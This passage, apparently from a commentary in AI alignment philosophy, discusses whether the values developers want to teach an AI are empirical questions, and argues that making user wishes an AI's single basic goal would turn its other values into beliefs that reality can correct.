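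Much of what developers want to teach an AI isn't an ultimate goal. What a particular group of people want, for example, is an empirical question. *Information about a human mind versus the world* (Heiphetz Solomon, 2026), another commentary on Sommer's article, treats learning about a mind as importantly different from learning about the world, but what is in people's minds is still a matter of fact. Researchers can ask people what they want, watch what they choose, and check a year later whether they are glad of it. What people *would* want if they knew more and had thought longer is as hard to check as anything in the table. That question is counterfactual, and it may have several equally good answers.

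If an AI's one basic goal were to do what its users want, the rest of its values would in effect be beliefs about its users. Reality would correct them to the same extent as other beliefs about people. Bushnaq accepts that a model could come to have such a goal, but points out that developers would first have to instill it cleanly enough for it to prevail over everything else the model had picked up in training. They would have to get only one value right instead of a long list. Whether they had succeeded would be a factual question about the model, and answering it would take a lot of work.
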